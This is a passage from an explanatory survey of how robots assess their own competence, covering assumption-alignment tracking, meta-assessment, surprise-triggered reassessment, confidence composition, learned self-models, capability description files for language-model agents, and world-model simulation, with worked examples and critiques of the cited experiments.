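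Historical performance would use the truck's past deliveries and those of other vehicles. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to give up chases early, or to wait in ambush where escape is hardest. The designers may never have thought of this, but another company's trucks might already have encountered it. A past record could then correct the model's scores. Israelsen and colleagues do not say how much weight to give one bad run on another street, or how similar two tasks must be before experience of one counts towards the other. They leave those thresholds to the competency standard, so a person still has to set them.

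## Checking the robot's assumptions while it works

Outcome assessment repeats any mistake in the truck's model, such as the false assumption that the gang never crosses the river. Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) can catch some of these mistakes because it checks the designers' assumptions during the task. A model learned from past trials then converts the results of these checks into a probability of success.

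*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on a simulated robot. A year later, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) generalised it and added a test on a real robot arm. A grant from the US Office of Naval Research supported both papers, and most of their authors worked at Brigham Young University. The Robot Report's *Teaching robots to assess their performance* (2018) describes the wider project, a five-year, $7.5 million programme that Brigham Young shared with Carnegie Mellon, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

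### From assumptions to a probability

The designers begin by listing what each of the robot's decision-making programs assumes. In the navigation study by Cao and colleagues, a simulated robot uses an overhead camera to reach its charger. One program turns the camera image into a map, another plans a path, and a third controls the wheels. The mapping program assumes that the image is recent and has little noise, that the robot is blue and the charger red, and that nothing else is either colour. The planner assumes that the obstacles stay still. The wheel controller assumes that the robot drives straight and at the expected speed. The designers also list assumptions about the programs' outputs, for example that a stationary wall stays in the same place from one map to the next.

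They then write an "alignment checker" for each assumption, a small program that uses the robot's observations to judge how well the assumption holds. The software smooths the results over time, weighting the latest reading at 0.7 and the earlier average at 0.3, so that one bad camera frame has less effect. Some assumptions are hard to check and others are easy to overlook, so Cao and colleagues add "progress checkers", which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered.

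Next, the software predicts the total cost of the task. In all three case studies the cost is time, and the prediction is

$$\hat{C} = t + \bar{C}_t \cdot \eta$$

Here $t$ is the time already spent, $\bar{C}_t$ is the planner's estimate of the time remaining if every assumption holds, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor learned from past trials. The navigation robot's planner calculates $\bar{C}_t$ as four seconds per path segment for turning, plus 1.2 times the path's length divided by the robot's top speed. A 200-metre path with five segments should take 20 + 24 = 44 seconds at a top speed of 10 metres per second.

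Every moment of a past trial supplies one value of $\eta$, the time the robot still needed divided by the time the planner expected. If the planner expected 40 more seconds and the robot took 120, $\eta$ is 3. During a new task, the software finds the past moments (15 in the 2022 version) whose checker readings were most like the current ones and gives the closest matches the most weight.

Finally, the software compares the predictions with the standard. Suppose the robot has been driving for 30 seconds, the planner expects 44 more, and there are three matches, with factors of 1, 1.5 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predicted total times are 74, 96 and 162 seconds. If the limit is 150 seconds, the first two are within it and their combined weight is 0.8, so the robot reports an 80 per cent chance of success.

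Unlike an outcome assessment, this figure can reflect problems missing from the planner's model, as long as something similar happened in an earlier trial. The designers therefore need a collection of trials in which things went wrong.

### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues created those trials by deliberately breaking the assumptions.

| Task | Standard | What the researchers varied | Training runs | Test runs |
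|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (simulated) | Reach the charger within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | Camera noise and distortion, wheel speed and drift | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Grid maze (simulated) | Reach the goal within limits on steps and collisions | Differences between the actual maze and the one the robot assumed | 1650, with at most one difference | 1500, with two differences |
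| Block arranging (real Sawyer arm) | Put nine blocks in order within 300 seconds | Camera hue, saturation, exposure and brightness | 30 | 30 |

The grid maze, like the doughnut run, is a Markov decision process. The robot uses value iteration to compute a policy for an assumed maze, which may have the wrong walls, actions, rewards or transition probabilities. Its sensors are also wrong 1 per cent of the time. Training on mazes with at most one error and testing on mazes with two shows whether the predictions carry over to harder cases.

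In the navigation study, runs with more detected violations per unit of time took longer to finish, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. The simulator stopped any run still going at 400 seconds, so the slowest runs would have taken longer than the data show.

In all three studies, the average predicted chance of success was clearly lower, from early on, for runs that later failed than for runs that succeeded. By the halfway point, the predictions separated successes from failures well in every study. They did so sooner in the navigation and block studies, where an overhead camera covers the whole scene, than in the grid maze. There, the robot senses only its immediate surroundings and has to move before it can find most of the errors.

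The alignment checkers provided most of the early warning. Predictions based only on progress were much worse in the first half of the navigation and block tasks, but eventually became just as good. This makes sense, because a robot with a noisy camera may drive normally for a while before it goes wrong.

### Changes during the task

Cao and colleagues also changed the conditions partway through a few runs. When they added camera noise to the navigation task after 60 seconds, the predictions based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The progress-based predictions stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then. When the noise started with the run and stopped after 60 seconds, the progress-based predictions were equally slow to recover.

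After a wheel was damaged, the robot began to drive in circles. The checkers detected the violated assumptions, but the software kept predicting success for a long time. The training runs had included wheel drift only between −2 and 2, and this drift was −4.5, so the nearest past examples were of robots that drifted a little and still arrived.

In the Sawyer arm test, a person moved each block away as the gripper reached for it. The alignment-based prediction stayed high for the full minute, partly because the checker for moving objects did not work properly and partly because the training runs contained nothing similar. The progress-based prediction fell within 30 to 40 seconds because the arm was making no progress. In the grid maze test, the robot started hitting newly added walls. The designers had written no alignment checker for collisions, so a progress checker that counted them gave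 the earlier warning. Combining both kinds of checker was the safest choice across these tests, although each scenario was run only once.

### Predicting whether the prediction is correct

The software in the wheel test had no way to recognise that its past experience was a poor guide. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second model for this purpose. They call AAT's prediction of success or failure the first-level assessment. The second-level assessment estimates the probability that this prediction is correct, from four inputs:

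- the average distance between the current checker readings and their nearest matches in the training data, which is large when the situation is unfamiliar
- the probability that the first level assigns to the outcome it predicts, so that a 30 per cent chance of success counts as a 70 per cent prediction of failure
- the cost so far divided by the predicted final cost
- the percentage of the task already completed

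The paper's abstract describes the third input as a ratio to the performance standard, but the formula divides by the predicted final cost. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, combines the inputs. It did better than the two other learning algorithms Cao and colleagues tried.

They measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions into ten bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If a robot always reports 80 per cent and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the error is 20 percentage points.

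| Method | AUC, navigation | Calibration error, navigation | AUC, Sawyer arm | Calibration error, Sawyer arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First level with extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First level with Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| First level with isotonic regression | 0.918 | 1.3% | 0.774 | 3.1% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

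On the Sawyer arm, the first level had an AUC of 0.774 and a calibration error of 24.4 per cent, while the second had an AUC of 0.948 and a calibration error of 2.6 per cent. The two AUCs measure different things, so the higher one does not show that the robot became better at predicting success. The first level's AUC measures how well it separates runs that succeed from runs that fail, and the second level's measures how well it separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

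A fairer test would convert the second level's output back into a chance of success. If the first level predicts success and the second level gives that prediction a 30 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of success is 30 per cent. Cao and colleagues leave combining the two levels to future work.

Calibration can also be improved without a second level. Platt calibration, which corrects the original probabilities with a fitted S-shaped curve, reduces the error on the Sawyer arm to 1.8 per cent. Isotonic regression works similarly, but its curve can take any shape that never decreases. Both methods leave the ranking of the runs almost unchanged, so they barely affect the AUC.

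The second level also learns from data that the original first level did not have. When Cao and colleagues gave the first level those data, its AUC on navigation rose to 0.985, above the second level's 0.939, but its calibration was still worse. On the arm, the extra data raised the first level's AUC only to 0.886.

All these figures come from individual moments, 31,486 of them in the navigation test and 5,612 in the Sawyer test. Cao and colleagues do not say whether moments from one run could appear in both the training and the test data. Neighbouring moments in a run are nearly identical and share an outcome, so such a split would make any model that learned from them look better than it is.

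The first level's certainty, used alone, was a surprisingly poor guide to whether it was right, with an AUC of about 0.57 on both tasks. Without that input, the other three still reached 0.925 on navigation and 0.941 on the arm, almost as high as all four together. The second level thus depends mainly on how familiar the situation is and how far the task has progressed.

### Recomputing the forecast after a surprise

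AAT needs past trials that resemble the present one. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, instead propose rerunning the simulations used for outcome assessment when the robot observes something its model did not predict. They object that Gautam's method, like other monitoring of a robot's condition, does not predict the outcome. That criticism is too strong, since even the 2022 version of AAT turns the checker readings into a distribution of completion times, but it does apply to a method that only lists violated assumptions.

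The trigger is a quantity called the surprise index. For an observation $e$ and a predicted probability distribution $p$, it is the total probability of everything less likely than $e$:

$$SI(e) = \int_{p(x)<p(e)} p(x)\,dx$$

An index near 0 means the observation is very surprising, and an index near 1 means it is close to what the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts that the truck will be 10 km along the road, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1 km. If the truck is at 9 km, the index is about 0.32. If it is at 8 km, the index is about 0.046, which would trigger a new assessment if the threshold were 0.05. When the software monitors several quantities, it uses the lowest index among them.

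Conlon and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery robot that could choose among three destinations on a map with craters and dust. The robot picked the destination with the highest confidence score, and it made 100 attempts with each method. When the obstacles did not move, one assessment at the start worked as well as event-triggered reassessment, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, the robot completed significantly more deliveries with event-triggered reassessment than with either other method. This shows that an updated forecast is better than an outdated one, but the experiment did not include a robot that reassessed at regular intervals.

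*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* makes that comparison. The researchers had a simulated robot drive a fixed route and measured its average surprise index over 20 runs in each of three conditions. They then repeated the experiment with a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, using sandbags as rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle.

| Condition | Average index, simulation | Average index, real robot |
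|---|---|---|
| The model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| The model omits the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An unexpected obstacle blocks the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order is the same in both settings, but the real robot's scores are closer together. If a model's predicted spread matched the real one, the index for each quantity would average about 0.5, and the lowest of several would average less. The accurate model's averages of 0.88 and 0.91 therefore imply that it predicted much more variation than occurred. This prevents false alarms but also means small problems will go unnoticed.

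The threshold determines how often the robot reassesses itself, from never after the start at 0 to almost constantly at 1. Across seven thresholds, higher values brought the robot's confidence closer to that of a robot that reassessed at every step (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but they also took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). The surprise check took 0.003 seconds, while a reassessment, which ran ten simulations in a detailed simulator, took about 46 seconds, on a route the robot was supposed to drive in 60. Israelsen and colleagues mention that reusing and extending the earlier simulations, instead of starting again, could reduce this time.

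The experiment measured error as the difference from constant reassessment, so the result does not show how well either robot predicted actual success. A new assessment also helps only if the model has improved since the last one. When the robot's camera detected the box, which had a printed tag to make it easy to recognise, the software added the box to the simulation. If the sensors cannot detect the cause of the surprise, the new simulations start from the right position but repeat the old mistake.

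In ten live demonstrations, the researchers placed a box in the robot's path. The surprise index fell, the software reran its simulations, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". A supervisor steered the robot around the box remotely, then handed control back. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence" and reached its goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the system works as designed, but not that an ordinary operator would make better decisions with it.

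### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A robot that checks several assumptions needs a rule for combining the results. AAT learns this rule from past trials. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues instead derive it from a formal proof of safety. Engineers can sometimes prove that a robot will stay safe as long as certain assumptions hold. While the robot works, monitors estimate the probability that each assumption holds, and the software combines these estimates into a probability that the proof still applies.

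The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Some assumptions always matter, such as that the vehicle responds to its controls as the model predicts, but others matter only at certain times. If the sonar program has detected an obstacle, it can't be overlooking that obstacle, so the assumption that it misses nothing is irrelevant. If it has detected none, the assumption that it raises no false alarms is irrelevant. (The formula in the paper accidentally swaps these two assumptions.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

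The vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails, because the proof covers only some of the safe cases. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore treat the combined confidence as a lower bound on the probability of safety. The bound is suitable for deciding when to switch to a backup controller, but it is too pessimistic as a forecast unless broken assumptions usually lead to failure.

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) works out the mathematics of combining the monitors' probabilities and tests several rules for doing so. If a proof needs two assumptions and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest rule multiplies them to get 0.72, which is correct if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are well calibrated. Averaging is riskier. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly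 fails, the average is 0.5, although the proof does not apply. A more cautious rule squares the product, which turns 0.72 into about 0.52.

Two simulated case studies each involved two assumptions. In one, a car with a weak engine had to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. In the other, the underwater vehicle had a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin. For the car, the monitors predicted success with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.67 separately, and 0.78 when their outputs were multiplied. For the underwater vehicle, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.66 separately, and 0.82 when multiplied in the same way. When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe 6 per cent of the time, so in these cases the lower bound was fairly close to a real forecast of success.

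Squaring the product made the underwater vehicle's estimates more cautious but raised their expected calibration error from about 11 to 24 per cent. The best AUC for that vehicle, 0.92, came from a rule fitted to data on how the monitors behave together. Like Cao's group, Ruchkin and colleagues found that using data from past runs, when available, works better than a fixed rule.

### The work of listing assumptions

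One advantage of a formal proof over AAT is that it cannot succeed until the engineers have written down the assumptions it needs. The engineers can still be wrong about the model the proof applies to. Israelsen and colleagues object that formal methods require strong assumptions about the task and the agent's design, and that these are less reliable when the situation is uncertain. Their concerns about AAT included the amount of computation its many checks require.

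Cao and colleagues concede that even identifying all the assumptions may be infeasible. In their own studies, they knew that the navigation robot relied on the camera's position but found it too hard to check, they had no alignment checker for collisions in the grid maze, and the Sawyer arm's checker for moving objects failed. Their main remedy is progress checkers, because slow progress can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. They say that FaMSeC uses only progress checkers, but this describes outcome assessment poorly, because outcome assessment produces a score before the robot has made any progress.

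AAT also takes a lot of work. The navigation robot's decision-making programs needed about 1100 lines of code, and its self-assessment needed more than 2700. Cao and colleagues point out that designers could have spent that effort on making the robot better at its task. If the robot rarely fails, or if its failures do little harm, that may be the wiser choice.

Designers may not need every checker, because many of them react to the same fault. Camera noise often made the wheel checkers report violations too. After 5 per cent of the task, the navigation software still distinguished successes from failures well using only the sensor checkers. But the tests included only camera and wheel faults, so they do not show whether sensor checkers would detect a blocked corridor or a moving obstacle.

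Overlapping checkers can also correct one another. In one block-arranging run, a slight change in lighting set off the checkers for brightness and the state of the table. The checkers for missing and hidden blocks reported no problem, the predicted chance of success stayed high, and the arm finished in just under a minute.

Cao and colleagues suggest that the developers of common robotics software could publish its assumptions along with ready-made checkers, so that new projects would not have to start from scratch. They also expect that writing checkers alongside the robot's programs would improve the programs, much as writing tests often helps developers write better code faster. They have not yet tested either idea.

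## Robots that consult a description of themselves

Some robots keep an explicit record of facts about themselves, such as how far their arm reaches or whether they have a gripper, and their software consults it before starting a task. One such record is a geometric model of the body, which a robot can learn from its own movements. An alignment checker can detect that a robot's camera is noisy, but it doesn't hold these facts.

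### Learning the shape of the body

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. Its software was given the number of body parts but not how they fitted together. The robot made a random movement, and two sensors measured how its body tilted. The software then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the measurements. It searched for a movement on which the models' predictions differed as much as possible, because trying that movement on the real robot would reveal the most about which models were wrong. After 16 movements, it kept the best model and used it to plan a way of walking.

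The method found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 7 and 8 of 30 for two versions that moved at random. The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot repeated the process, estimated the leg's new length with an average error of about 2 cm, and walked with a different gait. After the damage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, so it would not have detected a leg attached in the wrong place.

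A robot that doesn't know its own shape cannot directly check whether its model of itself is right. Disagreement among the candidate models had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual error, so it gives only a weak estimate of how confident the robot can be in its knowledge of its own body.

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a single neural network instead of competing candidates. A robot arm moved at random while five depth cameras recorded its shape in 7,888 poses. From these recordings, the network learned to predict the distance from a point in space to the arm's surface, given the arm's joint angles. Before the arm moves, a motion planner can use these distances to check whether any part of it would hit an obstacle.

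In simulation, Chen and colleagues set 100 tasks in which the arm had to touch a target without hitting a block. The planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them (97 per cent) were. The result does not show whether a safe path existed for the other five tasks.

The same model can diagnose damage. If the arm's observed shape differs greatly from the predicted one, the software searches for the joint angles that best explain the camera data. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick to the arm, all the inferred angles matched the commands, so the software classified the problem as a change in the body's shape. Updating the model then took about 50 new observations and eight minutes of training.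 The method assumes that only one of these two changes has happened. If so, a technician can use the diagnosis to decide what to repair, which would not be possible if the robot reported only a lower chance of success.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) later described a similar model that learns from video of a robot's random movements. These models can predict whether an arm will reach a cup, but not whether the gripper will drop it, which requires a record of the robot's skills.

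### Answering "can you do this?"

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built at Tufts University that answers spoken questions from a description of the robot's skills. Each skill has a script that lists its steps and conditions. Pre-conditions must be true before the robot starts, operating conditions must stay true throughout, and post-conditions should be true at the end. To dance, for example, the robot must start with its arms down and its head straight, and remain standing.

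When a person asks whether the robot can achieve a goal, the software looks for a skill whose post-conditions match the goal and checks that the robot can perform each step. If the skill has a stored success probability, the robot reports it. Otherwise, the software multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a robot has never fetched a cup, but it finds cups with probability 0.9, grasps them with probability 0.8 and carries them safely with probability 0.9:

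$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.648$$

The robot would report a chance of about 0.65. Like the simplest of Ruchkin's rules for combining monitors, this calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but poor lighting could make both the search and the grasp fail. If the search fails only when the grasp would have failed too, the chance that both succeed is 0.8 instead of 0.72, and the chance of completing the task rises to 0.72. Without the independence assumption, the overall chance could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The range widens quickly in longer tasks. For ten steps with a 0.9 chance of success each, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.35, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

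The system assigns a 0.5 probability of success to any basic action the robot has never tried. Three new actions in a row therefore give a 12.5 per cent chance of success, and seven give less than 1 per cent, even if all of them are easy. A supervisor who heard only the final figure could not tell whether the robot was almost certain to fail or had just never tried those actions.

Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It first reported a 0.9 probability of being able to dance, a value the researchers had set. After one successful dance, it reported 0.91667. The new value comes from treating the original 0.9 as 4.5 successes in five attempts and adding one more success. By the same arithmetic, a failure would have lowered the probability to 0.75.

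During the dance, the robot could correctly name its previous, current and next steps, but the software did not update the probability of success as the robot completed them. A robot already holding the cup would still report 65 per cent, although only the carrying step remained and its chance of success was 90 per cent. The probabilities also do not depend on the surroundings, so the robot would give the same answer for a clear table and a cluttered one. Frasca and colleagues propose simulating the task in the expected surroundings, which is similar to what FaMSeC does.

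### From a parts list to a list of capabilities

Many robots come with a file in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which lists the robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. The format has no standard way to state what the parts are for, so a program may find two moving fingers in the file without any indication that they form a gripper. *Extracting Semantics* (2026) describes a language model that identifies a robot's sensors and gripping tools from the URDF file and enters them in an ontology. *Taxonomy-Agnostic Neurosymbolic Grounding of Robot Kinematics* (2026) presents a similar method for fleets, where the software that assigns tasks has to find a robot with suitable hardware. Such an ontology can rule out a robot without a gripper, but it doesn't estimate how often a robot with one will succeed.

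In *EMOS*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested how much such a record helps a team of different robots. A language model reads each robot's URDF file and writes a "robot resume", a summary of how the robot moves and what it can perceive and handle. Other software adds calculated figures, such as the region the arm can reach. A central planner then assigns subtasks, and each robot's own language-model agent checks its subtask against the resume and can send it back.

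The researchers ran 519 simulated household tasks, none of which a robot could complete alone. Teams with resumes completed 37.8 per cent of them, and teams with only role descriptions written by people completed 15.6 per cent. Teams whose resumes lacked the calculated figures completed 23.6 per cent. The loss was greatest where reach mattered, with success at rearranging objects on one floor falling from 28.4 to 9.2 per cent. The simulator provided a perfect map and attached objects to the gripper on contact, so these differences mostly reflect planning rather than handling.

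A verbal description of a robot arm is evidently a poor substitute for its measurements. *PhysVLM* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness by giving a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, a map of the space the robot can physically reach.

### A file that includes what the robot does not know

*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) extends the description to cover the robot's software and what is unknown about the robot. A program generates a plain text file from the URDF file, the robot's configuration and its running software. The file lists the robot's structure, motors, sensors and software functions, and marks as "unknown" any value the program cannot establish.

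It also distinguishes between whether a command was accepted and what physically happened. When a gripper's controller reports success, the fingers have moved as commanded, but the gripper may still be empty. The robot in the study, a simulated one-armed TIAGo, had no sensor that could confirm it was still holding an object, so its file lists this as unknown. A language model without this information might easily treat "success" as proof that the robot had the object.

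A language-model agent reads a file describing the robot, checks a map of the objects around it, and inspects the software interfaces the task requires. If the evidence indicates that the robot can do the task, the agent writes and runs code for it. Otherwise, it records the task as blocked.

To test the file, Guarino and colleagues asked the agent to build a program that would pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. They ran the agent once with the file and once without it. Both runs used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same written specification, which contained no facts about the robot. The program had to work unattended after a reset of the simulator.

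| Measure | With the file | Without the file |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Yes, after 50.4 minutes | No, budget of 110 minutes exhausted |
| First verified approach to the can | 7.8 minutes | 26.4 minutes |
| Successful grasp attempts | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Calls to the language model | 103 | 186 |
| Text read by the language model | 8.5 million tokens | 20.3 million tokens |

The agent without the file had to calibrate the gripper by trial and error. In its early attempts, it also failed 13 times to find joint angles that would put the gripper in the intended position. The file supplied the relevant limits directly, so it plausibly caused much of the difference.

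One simulated run per condition is still very little evidence. If the 29 grasp attempts were independent, chance alone would put all four successes in the run with the file less than 1 per cent of the time. But the attempts were not independent, because the agent kept revising the same program, and one good or bad idea early in a run could affect every later attempt.

The experiment also measures how well the agent builds a program more than how accurately it assesses its own abilities. The agent's task was possible, so the results do not show how often it would attempt an impossible task or wrongly record a possible one as blocked. Measuring both error rates would require a mix of possible and impossible requests.

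Guarino and colleagues then asked the agent that had used the file to move a cube to the other side of a table. It adapted its program and completed the task without opening the file again, though it had kept its working state from the first task. Of its 13 grasp attempts, 8 succeeded. The second task took 94.5 minutes, almost twice as long as the first. There was no run from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear whether reusing the program saved any time.

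An earlier system by some of the same researchers uses a description of the robot to decide which tasks to hand over. *Modeling Self-Awareness in Embodied Task Planning with LLM-Driven Heuristics* (Suriani, Brienza and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.1 per cent task success across nine scenarios with a TIAGo robot, against 37.0 per cent for a baseline. According to Guarino and colleagues, the system chooses actions from a fixed list but does not physically carry them out, so the figures probably reflect the quality of its plans.

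*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) tests whether a language model can work out what body it has without a file describing it. Gemini 2.0 received a wheeled robot's sensor data but no information about the robot's hardware. Another language model gave Gemini's self-descriptions an average score of 3.27 out of 5. Gemini recognised that it was a mobile robot but not which model of robot, and a planner would need more detail than that to work out how far an arm reaches.

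### Declining what the robot cannot do

Language models often accept tasks that the robot cannot perform. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. In 1,067 of them, the robot lacked the necessary capability. One of these was to judge whether an orange smells bad, although the robot had only a camera and a gripper. The remaining 5,002 instructions had other faults, such as referring to an object that wasn't there.

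The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or questioned 39.0 per cent of all instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, did so for 16.5 per cent. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made it less cautious, perhaps because it found more ways around the obstacle.

Adding examples and a policy on when to decline raised the robotics model's score from 18.2 to 93.6 per cent on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction in the benchmark calls for caution, so a model that declined everything would score 100 per cent. The improvement therefore does not show that the model learned to tell possible tasks from impossible ones.

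Yeke and colleagues also count 188 cases in which GPT-5.4 proposed squeezing or lifting an object to learn something the robot supposedly could not sense. Whether these proposals are mistakes depends on what the robot can sense. In *META-Robot*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the robot's specifications for signals such as the torque in its joints. Their real robot used torque to pick out identical-looking bottles by weight in all eight trials. Folding a thin towel never worked without such signals but worked in five of eight trials with them.

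The agent also keeps a library that pairs each skill with checks on its result. These checks are much like the post-conditions in Frasca's scripts, except that the agent writes them itself. Removing them lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points across six sets of simulated tasks. Like Guarino's group, Feng and colleagues measured whether the robot completed its tasks, but not whether it correctly predicted which ones it could complete.

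A larger skill library did not always help. On one set of unfamiliar tasks, the agent succeeded 21.2 per cent of the time with a random half of its skills and 8.2 per cent with all of them. Feng and colleagues tried only one random selection of each size, so they cannot tell whether the extra skills distracted the agent or the smaller selection was lucky.

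## Robots that run on learned policies

Many newer robots have no written list of skills to look up. A single neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Researchers usually build a VLA by taking a model that interprets images and text and training it on demonstrations of robot tasks. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting VLA failures, reports that VLAs succeed 80 to 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

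Engineers cannot reuse outcome assessment for these robots without changes. Conlon and colleagues, who adapted it for an aircraft, list three assumptions behind it: a formula for the probability of each next state, a fixed policy and a stable reward function. Such a formula is rarely available for a machine with complex dynamics. If the machine's software replans at every step, it has no fixed policy. Engineers also often keep adjusting the reward function until the machine behaves well.

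One solution is to learn a model of the task from data and run the simulations with that model. Another is to look for signs of trouble in the camera images, the network's internal activity or its commands.

### Learning a simulator

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, forecast a robot's chance of succeeding at a task by simulating the task many times. They built a "world model", a neural network that learns from recorded movements how a robot's state changes when it acts. Every simulation starts from the same real observation. A planner proposes an action, the world model draws a possible next state at random, and these two steps repeat until the task ends. The forecast is the share of simulated trajectories that succeed.

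The world model learns the probability of a whole trajectory, one step at a time:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T \mid s_0, a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0,\dots,s_t, a_0,\dots,a_t)$$

Each step of a simulated run depends on the whole history, not just on the current state as in a Markov decision process. This keeps the run consistent. If a robot arm may be weak or strong, a model with memory can simulate one run with a weak arm throughout and another with a strong one. Without memory, the simulated arm's strength in effect varies from step to step, so the differences tend to average out.

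Acharya and colleagues tested the model on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. They compared its Brier scores with those of two simpler models.

| Condition | World model | Random but without memory | Memory but no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
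| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden changes in arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The model without randomness predicts a single future, so its forecast is always 0 or 1 and its Brier score equals its error rate. On the pole task with noise, it was wrong 48.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than random guessing. The world model's scores are harder to judge without knowing how often the robot succeeded. For example, if the arm succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, a constant forecast of 0.94 would also score about 0.06.

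The same trajectories can be used to estimate confidence in several outcomes. In one example, they gave 83 per cent confidence that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4 per cent chance that it would move faster than 0.8 metres per second.

This world model represents randomness in outcomes but not uncertainty due to limited training data. A second paper by Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), presents a preliminary way to separate the two by training several world models and comparing their forecasts. If they all forecast a 50 per cent chance of success, the outcome probably depends on chance. If half forecast 90 per cent and half 10 per cent, the average is the same, but more training data could resolve the disagreement.

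### A learned aircraft in the wind

Conlon and colleagues used a learned world model to fly a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. They trained the model on 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions. In each mission, the aircraft had 60 seconds to fly past as many of six targets as it could, in calm air or in a wind of about 7 metres per second. The researchers simulated 25 missions in each condition and applied generalized outcome assessment, the version based on ranked outcomes.

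| Predicted outcome, mean (standard deviation) | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery remaining | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

For a standard of at least three targets, the software reported very good confidence in calm air and an even chance in wind. For four or more, it reported very bad confidence in both.

The labels can overstate the odds. Conlon and colleagues define "very good" confidence as high certainty of success, and the software reported this level for finishing a calm mission with at least 40 per cent of the aircraft's battery left. But if the battery levels were roughly normally distributed, the aircraft would finish with that much charge only about 70 per cent of the time. The sample of 25 missions is also small. Even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

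The paper is unclear about where the simulated missions came from. A diagram shows the learned world model producing them, but according to the description of the experiment, they came from the Gazebo simulator. The scores respond sensibly to wind, but their accuracy is untested in either case because Conlon and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with the results of separate missions.

Each assessment took about 47 seconds, nearly as long as the mission. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while its software recalculates.

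### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A robot that relies on a camera can fail because it misreads the scene. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, estimate the probability that an image classifier has labelled a particular image correctly. They start from a lower bound:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{image}) \ge P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{image, familiar}) \times P(\text{familiar} \mid \text{image})$$

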